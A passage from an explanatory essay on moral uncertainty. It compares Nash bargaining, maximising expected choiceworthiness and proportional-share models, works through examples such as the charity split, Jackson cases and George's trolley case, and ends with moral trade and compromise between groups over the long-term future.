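|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

With equal credences, an even chance of A or C has a product of 0.5 and B has a product of 0.7, so the model ranks B higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt report that B beats every other option and every lottery when the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The upper limit of 0.7 comes from lotteries between A and B. A lottery with a chance t of B is worth 1 − 0.3t on theory 1 and 0.7t on theory 2. The best value of t is (1 − p)/0.3, capped at 1, so a person whose credence p is 0.7 or less should choose B outright. At 0.8, she should hold a lottery with a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of A, and at 0.9 the chance of B falls to one third. The lower limit of 0.3 follows in the same way from lotteries between B and C.

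MEC gives the same range if the two columns are on a common scale. The expected choiceworthiness of A is p, that of B is 0.7 and that of C is 1 − p, so MEC selects B when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Outside that range the two rules differ, because MEC selects A or C with certainty. They also differ at equal credences if one point on theory 2 is worth ten points on theory 1, since MEC then selects C while the Nash solution is still B.

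The galaxies example, in which s is the share of resources that goes to view C's uses, has an even better compromise. If C were linear like view L, and the disagreement point were zero on both views, the formula would set s equal to the credence in C, as in the two-option case. But more resources add no value on C once s reaches 0.001, so the solution is s = 0.001 for every credence in C from 0.001 upwards. The lone decision-maker gives 99.9 per cent of the galaxies to L's uses whether she is 99 per cent or 1 per cent sure of C.

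### The logarithm behind the formula

Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising a weighted sum of their logarithms:

p₁ × log(u₁(a) − d₁) + p₂ × log(u₂(a) − d₂) + …

This resembles the formula for expected choiceworthiness, with the logarithm of each theory's gain in place of its choiceworthiness. The logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so going from a gain of 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 2 to 4. A large gain on one theory is therefore poor compensation for a small gain on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion.

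They show the effect with two acts, a and b, two equally likely states of the world, and equal credence in two theories. Suppose the theories share a scale and the disagreement point is zero for both.

| Act | Values in state 1 (theory 1, theory 2) | Values in state 2 (theory 1, theory 2) | Expected value on theory 1 | Expected value on theory 2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
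| b | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1 | about 1.41 |

Each act has an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5, so MEC is indifferent between them. The Nash solution favours a. (The 2019 draft gives the products as roughly 0.58 and 0.5. Those are the logarithms of the correct figures to base 2, and they rank the acts the same way.)

In either state, though, act a gives one theory a value of 2 and the other a value of 1, so the outcome is as unequal as under act b. Act a's only advantage is that nobody knows beforehand which theory will do better.

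### Splitting a charity budget

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection to the model uses a case in which James has a fixed sum to give away and is deciding between a charity that fights poverty and one that improves animal welfare. He has some credence in a theory on which the poverty charity does far more good per pound, and some in a theory on which the animal charity does. On both theories, each pound given to a charity does as much good as the one before it.

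Many people in James's position want to split the money. Under MEC, a split is best only if returns diminish, so that each extra pound to a charity does less good than the last. Otherwise, James should give everything to one charity under MEC, unless the two tie exactly, in which case any division is equally good.

The Nash model does favour a split. The share that goes to the poverty charity plays the same part as λ in the two-option case, so with the worst outcome on each theory as the disagreement point, the best share equals the credence. If James has £10,000 and a credence of 0.7 in the theory that favours the poverty charity, he should give £7,000 to that charity and £3,000 to the other. But he can also stake the whole sum on a weighted coin:

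| What James does | Gain on theory 1 | Gain on theory 2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the poverty charity | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All to the animal charity | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| £5,000 to each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| £7,000 to poverty, £3,000 to animals | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| A 70% chance of all to poverty, 30% of all to animals | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 |

Under the model, the last two rows are equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin to decide where the whole amount goes.

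The tie arises because the model averages over the coin's two results to find each theory's expected gain before it takes logarithms. It therefore penalises a low expected gain on any theory, but not the riskiness of that gain. If it took the logarithm of each result before averaging, the coin would be the worst possible choice, because one of the theories gains nothing whichever way it lands. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the model does not favour acts that are safe on every theory over acts that will turn out either extremely well or extremely badly on every theory.

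MEC would also value the split and the coin equally in this case, so the tie doesn't count against the Nash model alone. The objection undermines the claim that the model explains why people want to split. The problem is clearer if a sponsor offers to add 1 per cent to the money provided that it all goes to one charity. The coin would then have the higher product, and under the model James would have to toss it.

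Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one defence of tossing a coin to choose a charity, which is that if a great many donors did so, the total would divide between the charities in almost the same proportions as if everyone had split their money. They reply that this uses a rule about moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem among donors. They would rather first work out how one person should act, and then ask which policies work well when many people follow them.

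Greaves has another reason for doubting that the preference for splitting supports the model. People also want to split their money when they are sure about morality and unsure only about the facts, such as which of two malaria charities saves more lives. With a single theory, the formula maximises expected choiceworthiness, so it can't favour a split. Kaczmarek and colleagues, however, think that a good rule for moral uncertainty should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble. If they are right, Greaves's comparison with factual uncertainty is a much weaker objection, but the tie between splitting and a coin toss is a more serious problem for the model, since a coin toss is a gamble.

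The coin also shows that the model isn't just MEC with an unusual choice of units. If James has equal credence in the two theories, giving everything to either charity has a product of zero, but flipping a fair coin between them has a product of 0.5. Under expected utility theory, a lottery between two equally good options is never better than either of them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat this as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from MEC must break one of the axioms of expected utility theory.

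### Why the Nash solution and not another

Economists have proposed other solutions to bargaining problems, and Greaves gives two reasons for using Nash's. The first is that it is the outcome rational parties would reach in several plausible bargaining procedures, such as taking turns to make offers. This reason is weak for moral theories, since no one is actually making offers. The second is that it follows from attractive axioms. Kaczmarek and colleagues list Nash's original four:

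- Changing the unit or zero point of a party's scale makes no difference.
- No feasible alternative is better for one party and at least as good for all the others.
- Parties in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won makes no difference.

The weighted version gives up the third axiom, since theories with different credences should not count equally.

The best-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, replaces the fourth axiom with one about what happens when a party's prospects improve. In its basic form, each party receives the same fraction of the most it could possibly gain. The two solutions can differ. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 1), credences are equal and the disagreement point is zero. The Nash solution is the middle option. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a lottery worth about 0.64 on each theory, because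 the most that either could gain is 1 and they must gain equal fractions of it. Its defenders can argue that the most a party could gain ought to count, even if the parties can't all gain that much, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this argument is about as good for theories as for people. They use the Nash solution because it is the standard one, and leave its rivals for others to investigate.

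Kalai's "proportional" solutions fix the ratio between the parties' gains, which makes sense only if the gains have a common unit. Using them would therefore give up the attraction of bargaining without such a unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs no common unit, but it would not help with James's coin, since it too depends only on each theory's expected gains.

### From a tentative verdict to an open question

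In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively ranked the Nash model below at least one version of MEC. They gave two main reasons. The model's kind of moral risk aversion means that James can stake everything on a coin, and its verdicts depend on whether a person settles her choices one at a time or together. They thought the best argument for the model was its greater resistance to fanaticism, though they weren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake. In the abstract of their 2023 working paper, they still tentatively judge MEC superior.

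In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt no longer favour either approach and call it "an open question" which is better. They say that the Nash model does much of what people hoped a moral parliament would do, but that a "structural" version of MEC does too. Such a version sets the exchange rate between theories from the theories' own numbers, for example by making the distance from the worst to the best available option equal for each theory. MEC and the Nash model agreed about option B on that scale.

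Kaczmarek and colleagues have since built a bargaining model around the idea that a person should divide her resources in proportion to her credences. They claim that no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports doing so, but James does exactly that on Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model. That model does not always give proportional shares, however. Suppose that James has equal credence in the two theories, and that on theory 1 the value of the money given to the poverty charity grows only with its square root, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The formula then gives that charity a third of the budget instead of half. Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the Nash solution but change the disagreement point to the proportional split, so that each theory starts with its share of the money.

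## Giving each moral theory a share of the resources

A person could use her credences to divide her money and time among moral theories, rather than as exponents in a formula, as in the Nash model. Each theory would get a share equal to her credence in it, and an imaginary representative of the theory could spend that share or trade it with the other representatives.

Lloyd's 2022 working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* introduces the idea with a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 0.4 in a theory on which the best use is to help future generations by fighting climate change. The two theories agree about everything else. Lloyd thinks she should give 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to the climate, and he calls this response Proportionality.

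Under my favourite theory, she would give everything to health, and MEC usually favours a single charity too, as it did for James. Suppose that, on each theory, a dollar to its preferred cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other, and that the theories share a scale. If h is the percentage that goes to health, the expected choiceworthiness is:

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

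This rises with h, so under MEC the banker should give all her money to health.

Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that not everyone shares the intuition behind Proportionality, but point out that it already guides how large sums are allocated. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy adopted a policy of dividing its money among several "worldviews", each a mix of moral and factual beliefs. The intuition could still be a bias. Lloyd mentions that many savers divide their money evenly among whatever funds their provider offers, so they put four fifths into bonds if offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks if offered four stock funds and one bond fund. He replies that his intuition about the banker holds up much better on reflection than any inclination to split in cases like these. That is one person's report, so the case for the approach rests mostly on how it handles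 harder decisions.

### Trading money for working time

The banker's two representatives have nothing to trade, because each wants as much money as possible for its own cause. Each spends its own share, so the money is split 60–40. A trade becomes possible when the representatives value different resources differently.

Lloyd's example is Kathleen, who is choosing a career and deciding where to donate. On one theory, the world most needs donations to global health charities, while on the other it most needs people like her to do climate research. Lloyd uses algebra, but invented numbers make the trade easier to follow. Kathleen has a credence of 0.5 in each theory, £100,000 in savings and 80,000 hours of work ahead of her. She can earn £50 an hour as a software developer or £20 an hour as a researcher.

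1. Each representative starts with £50,000 and 40,000 hours.
2. Without a trade, the health representative would spend its hours on software and give £2.05 million to health charities. The climate representative would spend its hours on research and give its savings and wages, £850,000 in all, to climate charities.
3. The climate representative offers to buy 20,000 of the other's hours. It will pay with all its savings and everything it earns from 60,000 hours of research, which comes to £1.25 million.
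4. The health representative accepts, because those hours would have earned only £1 million in software.

Kathleen therefore spends three quarters of her working life on research and a quarter on software, and gives £2.3 million to health charities and nothing to climate charities. The climate representative gains 20,000 hours of research and loses £850,000 of donations. This is a good deal if, according to its theory, an extra hour of research does more good than a £42.50 donation.

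Two part-time careers may be unrealistic. If research is worth doing only full time, the climate representative has to buy all 40,000 of the other representative's hours. It can offer at most £1.65 million, but those hours would earn £2 million in software development. In that case, Kathleen should be a software developer and split her donations equally.

The representatives can also trade across time. In another of Lloyd's cases, a person has 100 units to spend now on goods D or E and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. She has equal credence in two theories. On the first, each unit of D is worth 10, E is worth 2 and F is worth 1. On the second, D is worth 1, E is worth 2 and F is worth 10. If each theory's representative spends half the budget each time, the total is worth 750 on each theory. If the second theory's representative instead gives up its half now in return for the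 whole later budget, she buys only D now and only F later, which is worth 1,100 on each theory.

### Jackson cases

In some decisions, the sensible option is one the person knows is not the best. Philosophers call these Jackson cases, after Frank Jackson, who developed them for uncertainty about facts. In the standard version, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer thinks each shaft equally likely. If she blocks the right shaft, everyone survives. If she blocks the wrong one, everyone drowns, and if she blocks neither, ten die. She should block neither, even though she knows that blocking one of the shafts would save everyone.

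Moral uncertainty produces cases like this too, and a rigid rule of proportional spending fails in them. Lloyd imagines a person with 100 units to spend and equal credence in two theories, on which a unit of each good has these values:

| Good | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −10 |
| Y | 9 | 9 |
| Z | −10 | 10 |

If each representative buys its favourite good, the person ends up with 50 units of X and 50 of Z, which is worth zero according to both theories. If both buy Y, the result is worth 900 according to each. The representatives can therefore agree to buy Y.

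Other agreements would also beat the proportional split. For example, the person could buy 40 units of X and 60 of Y. Lloyd chooses among them with a rule he calls Position Maximin. He first lists the deals on the Pareto frontier and removes any that would leave a representative worse off than having no deal. For each representative, he then scores each deal by the fraction of deals on the list that the representative likes no better than that one. The winner is the deal whose lowest score is highest. Here, half the list includes some X and the other half some Z, so the winner is the deal in the middle, 100 units of Y.

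The rule needs only rankings, so it can cover theories that neither MEC nor the Nash model can handle, such as especially risk-averse ones. But its results depend on how many deals are on the list. Suppose the only deals are P, Q and R, and one representative ranks them in that order while the other ranks them in reverse. The rule selects Q. If the list gains two more deals that both representatives rank between P and Q, the rule selects the one next to Q, even though both representatives still rank P, Q and R as before.

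Kaczmarek and colleagues instead use the Nash formula with the proportional split as the disagreement point. They leave out the exponents because credences already determine the shares. In their charity case, Jane's money can go to a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets. If f, c and m are the fractions that go to each, the value is 10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism. With equal credences, the proportional split is worth zero on both theories. Giving everything to bed nets is worth 3 on both, and the product of these gains, 9, is the highest of any division.

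If Jane's credence in utilitarianism is 0.9, a partial deal still benefits both representatives on the numbers above, although Plant (2022) suggests in *Wheeling and dealing*, a report on what he calls internal bargaining, that a theory with far more money than its rival might prefer outspending it to compromising. Each pound for contraception cancels out a pound for fertility, so both representatives do better if those two pounds buy bed nets. The formula gives 78 per cent to fertility and 22 per cent to bed nets.

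Leaving out the exponents, however, brings back the problem that the shares depend on how theories are divided into versions. If Jane's utilitarianism is two almost identical theories with a credence of 0.45 each, the bargain has three parties, and the share for fertility rises to 80 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the choice between the two forms of the formula as unimportant for their purposes. Lloyd's rule does not have this problem, because an extra representative with the same ranking cannot change the lowest score.

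### Choices between indivisible options

Many moral choices do not involve a budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless someone pushes a man called George into its path. The person who could push him has a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which she should, and 0.9 in a theory on which pushing him would violate his rights. She must either push George or not, so she cannot divide the choice between the theories in proportion to her credences.

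One solution is to hold a lottery in which each representative's chance of making the decision equals the credence in its theory. The representatives can sign contracts before the draw. This works well in the mineshaft case with the giraffes and canaries. Without a contract, the Singer and Kagan representatives expect 15 and 7.5, since each has an even chance of choosing which shaft to block. If they agree to block neither shaft, they get 16 and 8 on the figures that Kaczmarek and colleagues print, or 18 and 9 on a count of the survivors, so both sign whichever figures are used.

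In George's case the representatives have nothing to trade, so there is a 10 per cent chance that the person pushes him. The three authors disagree about this, and one finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real but the person does whatever was most likely to win, so she doesn't push George. The moral parliament uses the same device, and here too the stakes make no difference when the representatives have nothing to trade.

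If there are many indivisible units to give out, such as 100 separate grants, Lloyd would hold a separate lottery for each, so the results would usually be close to proportional. Shares also help in the case of James, who could stake his whole donation on a coin toss under the Nash model, because the bargaining now starts from an actual split of the money. But if a sponsor adds 1 per cent on condition that all the money goes to one charity, both representatives would agree to a weighted coin toss, because each expects to gain from it. If James then simply chose the charity more likely to win the toss, he would give everything to the poverty charity.

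Plant considers someone who would prefer meat to a salad, but who has a credence of 0.4 in a theory on which eating meat is seriously wrong and 0.6 in a theory on which either choice is permissible. Splitting the plate between meat and salad would be a poor compromise, and so would a lottery, because neither takes account of how much more the choice matters on the first theory. Plant's solution is a trade over time, in which the representative of the second theory gives up the meat in return for something else, such as more charity work later. If it insisted on the meat, the other representative would have no reason to cooperate when their positions were reversed. The trade only works if the person has later decisions to make and the representatives can bargain about them now.

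### Demanding theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues also use their model to limit how much morality can require of people who are morally uncertain. In one example, a man is deciding whether to spend a few thousand dollars on his dream car or on bed nets that would save a child's life. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits either, but he has some credence in Singer's view that keeping the money is seriously wrong. Because giving is permissible on both theories and keeping the money may be gravely wrong, MEC favors giving even if his credence in Singer's view is fairly small.

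In the shares model, the Singer representative gives away its portion of the money. The common-sense representative doesn't object to giving away its own portion but has no reason to do so. Kaczmarek and colleagues stipulate that either choice is appropriate, so the man may give everything or only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view. Plant reaches a similar answer and estimates that someone with a credence of 0.1 would give about 10 per cent, or perhaps a bit more.

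This latitude comes from stipulating that the common-sense representative is indifferent, not from the bargaining. If the representative really is indifferent between the gift and the car, giving everything is better on one theory and worse on neither, and one of the axioms behind the Nash solution requires the parties to accept any such improvement. If the gift is even slightly more choiceworthy than the car on common-sense morality, the representative should prefer to give as well. The model therefore permits the car only if common-sense morality is exactly neutral about the gift and the axiom doesn't apply.

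### Learning more about morality

People study ethics partly because they hope to make better decisions, so an account of moral uncertainty should explain when that is worth the cost. Plant doubts that internal bargaining can do so, because each representative is already certain of its own theory. His example is a philanthropist with a credence of 0.4 in theory A and 0.6 in theory B, who expects that further study would leave her at 0.5 in each. One representative would gain resources and the other would lose them, so they would disagree about whether she should study. (Plant has A losing and B gaining, which is the wrong way round.)

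Lloyd offers a solution, using the case with goods X, Y and Z. Before spending her 100 units, the person can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which theory is true. Without the oracle, the representatives agree on Y, which is worth 900 to each. With it, each is certain that the oracle will name its own theory and that all 100 units will then go to the good that theory ranks highest, which is worth 1,000. Both are therefore willing to pay up to 100 units of choiceworthiness, the same figure that MEC gives.

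The point also holds for ordinary study, which is less conclusive than an oracle. Suppose that the philanthropist can take a test that favours the true theory 80 per cent of the time. A's representative, who is sure that A is true, expects the test to raise A's share from 40 per cent to about 61 per cent on average. B's representative, who is sure that B is true, expects B's share to rise from 60 per cent to about 74 per cent. They can't both be right, but neither has a reason to oppose the test. They would disagree only about an inquiry that they expected to be biased, such as reading books by supporters of one side. Plant's philanthropist is an odd case because someone who expects a fair inquiry to leave her credence at 0.5 should have a credence of 0.5 already.

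### Are the shares an assumption?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive what each theory gains from a formula in which credences act like bargaining power, without assuming that any theory is entitled to a portion of the money. The resulting split is sometimes proportional and sometimes not. The shares model instead starts from the proportional split. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" Proportionality as the default, so its agreement with the intuition about the banker can't count as independent evidence for either the theory or the intuition.

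Defenders of the shares model reply that rival models also rest on assumptions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt choose a disagreement point by asking which one makes the model give sensible advice, while the shares model bases its disagreement point on the market, where people start with their own property and trade only when both sides benefit. The market analogy explains why the representatives should be free to trade, but it doesn't explain why their starting shares should equal the credences in their theories, because property rights protect people with interests of their own and theories have no interests.

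The two models disagree when the value of giving to a cause does not increase linearly with the amount given, as in the last version of James's case. Lloyd gives the banker's health theory the same square-root curve. The Nash formula, with a credence-weighted lottery as the disagreement point, then allots about half of her money to health instead of 60 per cent. Lloyd interprets the curve as risk aversion, which makes the health representative accept less to avoid the lottery. He sees no reason why a risk-averse theory should get a smaller share.

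The same curve could also mean that health charities do less good with each extra dollar. In that case, the split should probably depend on the curve, and the proportional rule looks crude. The health representative would keep spending its full 60 per cent on health unless something else did more good according to its own theory.

### Representatives as owners

Of the models of moral uncertainty, the one that gives each theory a share of the resources is most like a civilisation whose groups own and trade galaxies. In both cases, each party can use its holdings without anyone's permission. The disagreement point is the outcome if they all do so, and a deal has to improve on that. By contrast, a small theory has only its votes in the moral parliament, and only an exponent and a stipulated starting point in the Nash model.

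In the galaxies example, the representative of the satiable view C begins with 99 per cent of all resources, and the representative of the linear view L begins with 1 per cent. C's representative wants only 0.1 per cent, so it can't gain from any deal, and the Nash product is zero whatever the two do. If the rule about indifferent representatives applies here too, it is appropriate for L's uses to get anything from 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. If C's adherents would value extra resources even slightly, its representative keeps its whole holding and L's uses get exactly 1 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent in the previous section's version of the Nash model.

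Ownership of particular places changes this. Suppose that each representative starts with its share of every galaxy, and that C's representative wants the whole Milky Way and has no use for other galaxies. L's representative can then offer its 1 per cent of the Milky Way in exchange for C's 99 per cent of all the other galaxies, and C's representative gives up nothing it values by agreeing. The result is again the Milky Way settlement. A real minority that owned a small part of the Milky Way could make the same offer.

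The approach also shares some of the problems of ownership. In the comments on the forum version of *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd explains that a representative who objects to another's plans can pay the other to change them, so harm to the first becomes a cost to the second. A commenter replied that this lets polluters charge for not polluting. A representative could even threaten to do something it doesn't much want to do, just to extract a payment. And if doing harm takes fewer resources than doing good, a fringe theory could cause a lot of trouble with a small share.

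When a person's credences change, Lloyd recalculates every trade as if she had always held her present credences, so that her past beliefs don't bind her. The same commenter pointed out that a representative who saves and invests would then have to share the proceeds with representatives who spent everything. Groups that own resources, by contrast, usually keep what they have saved.

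## Trade between groups that value the long-term future differently

In the shares model, imaginary representatives trade one person's money and time on behalf of moral theories, whereas groups with different values can trade resources they actually own. If enough of these deals succeed, people who never agree about ethics could still bring about a future that each of them considers excellent.

### What counts as a moral trade

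Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals. Paul thinks animals don't matter morally, but he gives 10 per cent of his income to charities that help the world's poorest people. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Paul gives up a small convenience, and in return a cause he cares about gets several hundred dollars more a year. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, though for different reasons.

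Ord defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. This includes paying a stranger to become a vegetarian, even if the stranger gains only money. Ord calls a trade pure when every party thinks the outcome is morally better. Two charity directors who swap a car for a website redesign are not making a moral trade, even if both think the world is better for it, because the swap depends on their different needs rather than on differences in their moral views.

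People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to an opposing gun control charity. They agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead, which they both support. Jane's money went to bed nets for the same reason, but here two people have to keep the agreement. The deal can still make sense if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each regards the two opposing gifts as equivalent to an unopposed gift of $500 to their own side. They should still make the deal if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could give $1,000 to Oxfam to match Rebecca and still give $9,000 to gun control.

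### Trust, and what people would have done anyway

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. One is factual trust, which is confidence that the other person is keeping the deal. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, and the deal has no natural end. Friends may believe each other. Others can ask for receipts, end the deal if the other side lapses, or put money into escrow that they lose if they cheat.

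Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. Contracts can't help with this, and even Paul may not know what he would have done. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between people who know each other's character. Offers to trade can also encourage bad behaviour, since someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping others will pay him to stop.

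Some moral views make people less trustworthy partners. Ord notes that most forms of consequentialism imply that people should break a deal when that would do more good, if nobody can enforce the deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation. This is a problem for the Milky Way settlement, in which total utilitarians take all the other galaxies. If they later became strong enough to take the Milky Way as well, they would have a moral reason to do so. The other group therefore needs some protection besides the utilitarians' promise.

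Few moral trades have been documented. During the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes, so that a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Thousands of people could post offers on these sites. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before any trades took place, presumably because of unresolved legal questions. The vote swaps show that some people will make a one-off trade with a stranger, but they are weak evidence about whether large groups would keep a permanent agreement.

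### Compromise instead of a contest

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, considers groups that compete for control of the whole future. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems exactly as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wild habitats. The two sides are racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, and each has an even chance of winning. Each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the contest has an expected value of 50 for each.

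The animal welfarists could instead offer to eliminate only 60 per cent of the suffering animals. They would choose the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on, and keep some of every species. If the ecologists think this is 60 per cent as good as victory, each side is certain to get 60 per cent of the value of winning. The numbers are invented, but the gain doesn't depend on the exact figures. Both sides gain because each cares about some parts of what it wants more than others, and can concede the parts that matter least to it.

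Tomasik thinks the terms of such a deal will roughly follow each side's chance of winning the contest, which depends on its money, influence and technology. He accepts that "might makes right" in these bargains, however unfair that seems. A chance of winning gives a small group bargaining strength, much as the imaginary lottery does for a small party in the moral parliament. In the galaxies example, supporters of the satiable view C have this reason to make a deal only if supporters of the linear view L have a real chance of taking everything.

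This argument seems to prove too much, because it implies that countries should rarely go to war and that opposing campaigns should regularly agree to cancel their spending. Tomasik suggests several reasons why such compromises often don't happen. Each side may overestimate its own chances, or may not want to admit that it is less effective. Some people also refuse to give up something they hold sacred for money, though they may accept a concession on another sacred matter. Better information could reduce overconfidence, but it would do much less about refusals to trade what people hold sacred.

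Some groups might prefer a contest to an even split. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, a guaranteed half is worth M²/4 to this agent, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2 on average. He thinks such agents are rare. Two of them could avoid the losses from fighting by letting a coin toss decide who gets everything. Ord suggests a similar toss for two people who would achieve more by working together on either person's project than by working separately.

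### Partial agreement plus trade

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues for trade on a cosmic scale. The essay, part of the collection *Better Futures*, starts by assuming that a great future is a narrow target, meaning that most futures would miss most of the achievable value even if they were much better than the present. In the same collection, MacAskill (2025) calls a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. A near-best future has at least 90 per cent of that value. "Best" means best on the correct moral view, and a reader who thinks there are no moral facts can substitute the preferences she would have after ideal reflection.

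We could hit the target if nearly everyone adopted the correct moral view and acted on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely whether or not objective moral facts exist. If such facts exist, they may strike most people as strange, and people who learned them might not want to follow them. If they don't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view. Even two committed utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and if the target is narrow, each could lose most of the value because of that disagreement.

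They therefore think the most likely route is for only some people to reach the correct view, want to spend most of their resources on it, and trade with everyone else. This group's share of power could be small, though not below about one in a million. The essay compares them to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because the other owners would rather have his money. A minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could similarly pay an indifferent majority to treat them well, if good treatment cost little.

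The Milky Way settlement would be the most extreme trade of this kind. In his forum summary of the essay, MacAskill calls trade in general the most likely way to get close to the best future, but "far from guaranteed". Even allowing for trade, he now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible, up from an earlier estimate of less than 1 per cent.

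### Differences that make trade pay

Two groups that want the same resources for different purposes have no obvious deal to make. Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences that could make a deal possible, even in a technologically mature civilisation.

| Difference | Example | Possible deal |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One group values its own solar system most, and the other has no preference | The first stays near home and the other takes distant regions |
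| Kind of resource | One group wants habitable planets, and the other wants energy | They swap planets for stars |
| Patience | One group wants resources soon, and the other doesn't mind when it gets them | The first gets less in total, but earlier |
| Attitude to risk | One group wants a safe share, and the other cares only about the average | The second takes the uncertain resources |

The example of swapping planets for stars comes from Tomasik. He imagines one side that wants to build as many paperclips as possible and another that wants to fill the universe with simulations of happy lives. The paperclip makers need iron and carbon from planets, and the simulations need energy from stars. Both views could be linear, but the two sides place different relative values on planets and stars.

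Groups that differ in patience can both gain from trade. Suppose an impatient group values a unit of resources next century at half the value of a unit now, while a patient group values them equally. If the patient group gives the impatient group one unit now in exchange for 1.5 units next century, the patient group gains 0.5 units by its own valuation. The impatient group values what it gives up at 0.75 and what it receives at 1, so it gains 0.25.

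Groups with different attitudes to risk can gain from trade. Only one side needs to be averse to risk, as when an insurance company sells policies to people who fear a loss that the company can easily bear. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself and little else. Her chance of winning the whole universe in a contest may be minuscule, but a rival would lose almost nothing by giving her a share large enough for one copy. Some risks would remain even with excellent information. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that a civilisation may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group that doesn't mind the risk could accept that galaxy and give up less in return.

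They also expect less trade based on different expectations, a common reason investors trade, because superintelligent advisers might bring those expectations closer together. The same technology could make contracts very hard to break and negotiations almost free, which would ease Ord's problem of factual trust.

Distance makes negotiation slower and trust harder. Tomasik imagines representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light-years wide, meeting at its centre. He calculates that travelling there and sending back the decisions would take 110 million years. They might still hold about 10,000 rounds before the expansion of the universe cut them off, though he admits that this figure ignores the growing distances. No one could easily check that a remote galaxy was keeping its promises, or stop it from destroying the inspectors. Tomasik therefore favours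 dividing up the universe before anyone sets out, or sending the same agreed mixture of settlers everywhere so that each faction can watch the others locally. Moorhouse and MacAskill also mostly have in mind trading claims to resources that nobody has reached yet.

### Hybrid goods and linear views

Groups can also gain by sharing resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both, even when the best use on one view is nearly worthless on the other. In their example, a hedonist group cares only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom. The two groups could create one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, instead of building separate ones. Such a society is a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores highly on both views.

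Suppose both groups have linear views and each holds half of all resources. If they build separate societies and neither values the other's, each gets 50 per cent of the value it could have had with all the resources. If a mixed society is 80 per cent as good as a pure one on both views, each group gets 80 per cent when they build only mixed societies. If a mixed society were less than half as good as a pure one, neither group would want this trade.

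Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a follow-up to the earlier essay, points out that two groups with equal shares and linear views can at most double their value through hybrid goods, because even the best possible hybrid would only raise each group from 50 per cent to 100. A hundredfold gain would require about a hundred groups and a single good that was nearly ideal for all of them, and such a good probably doesn't exist.

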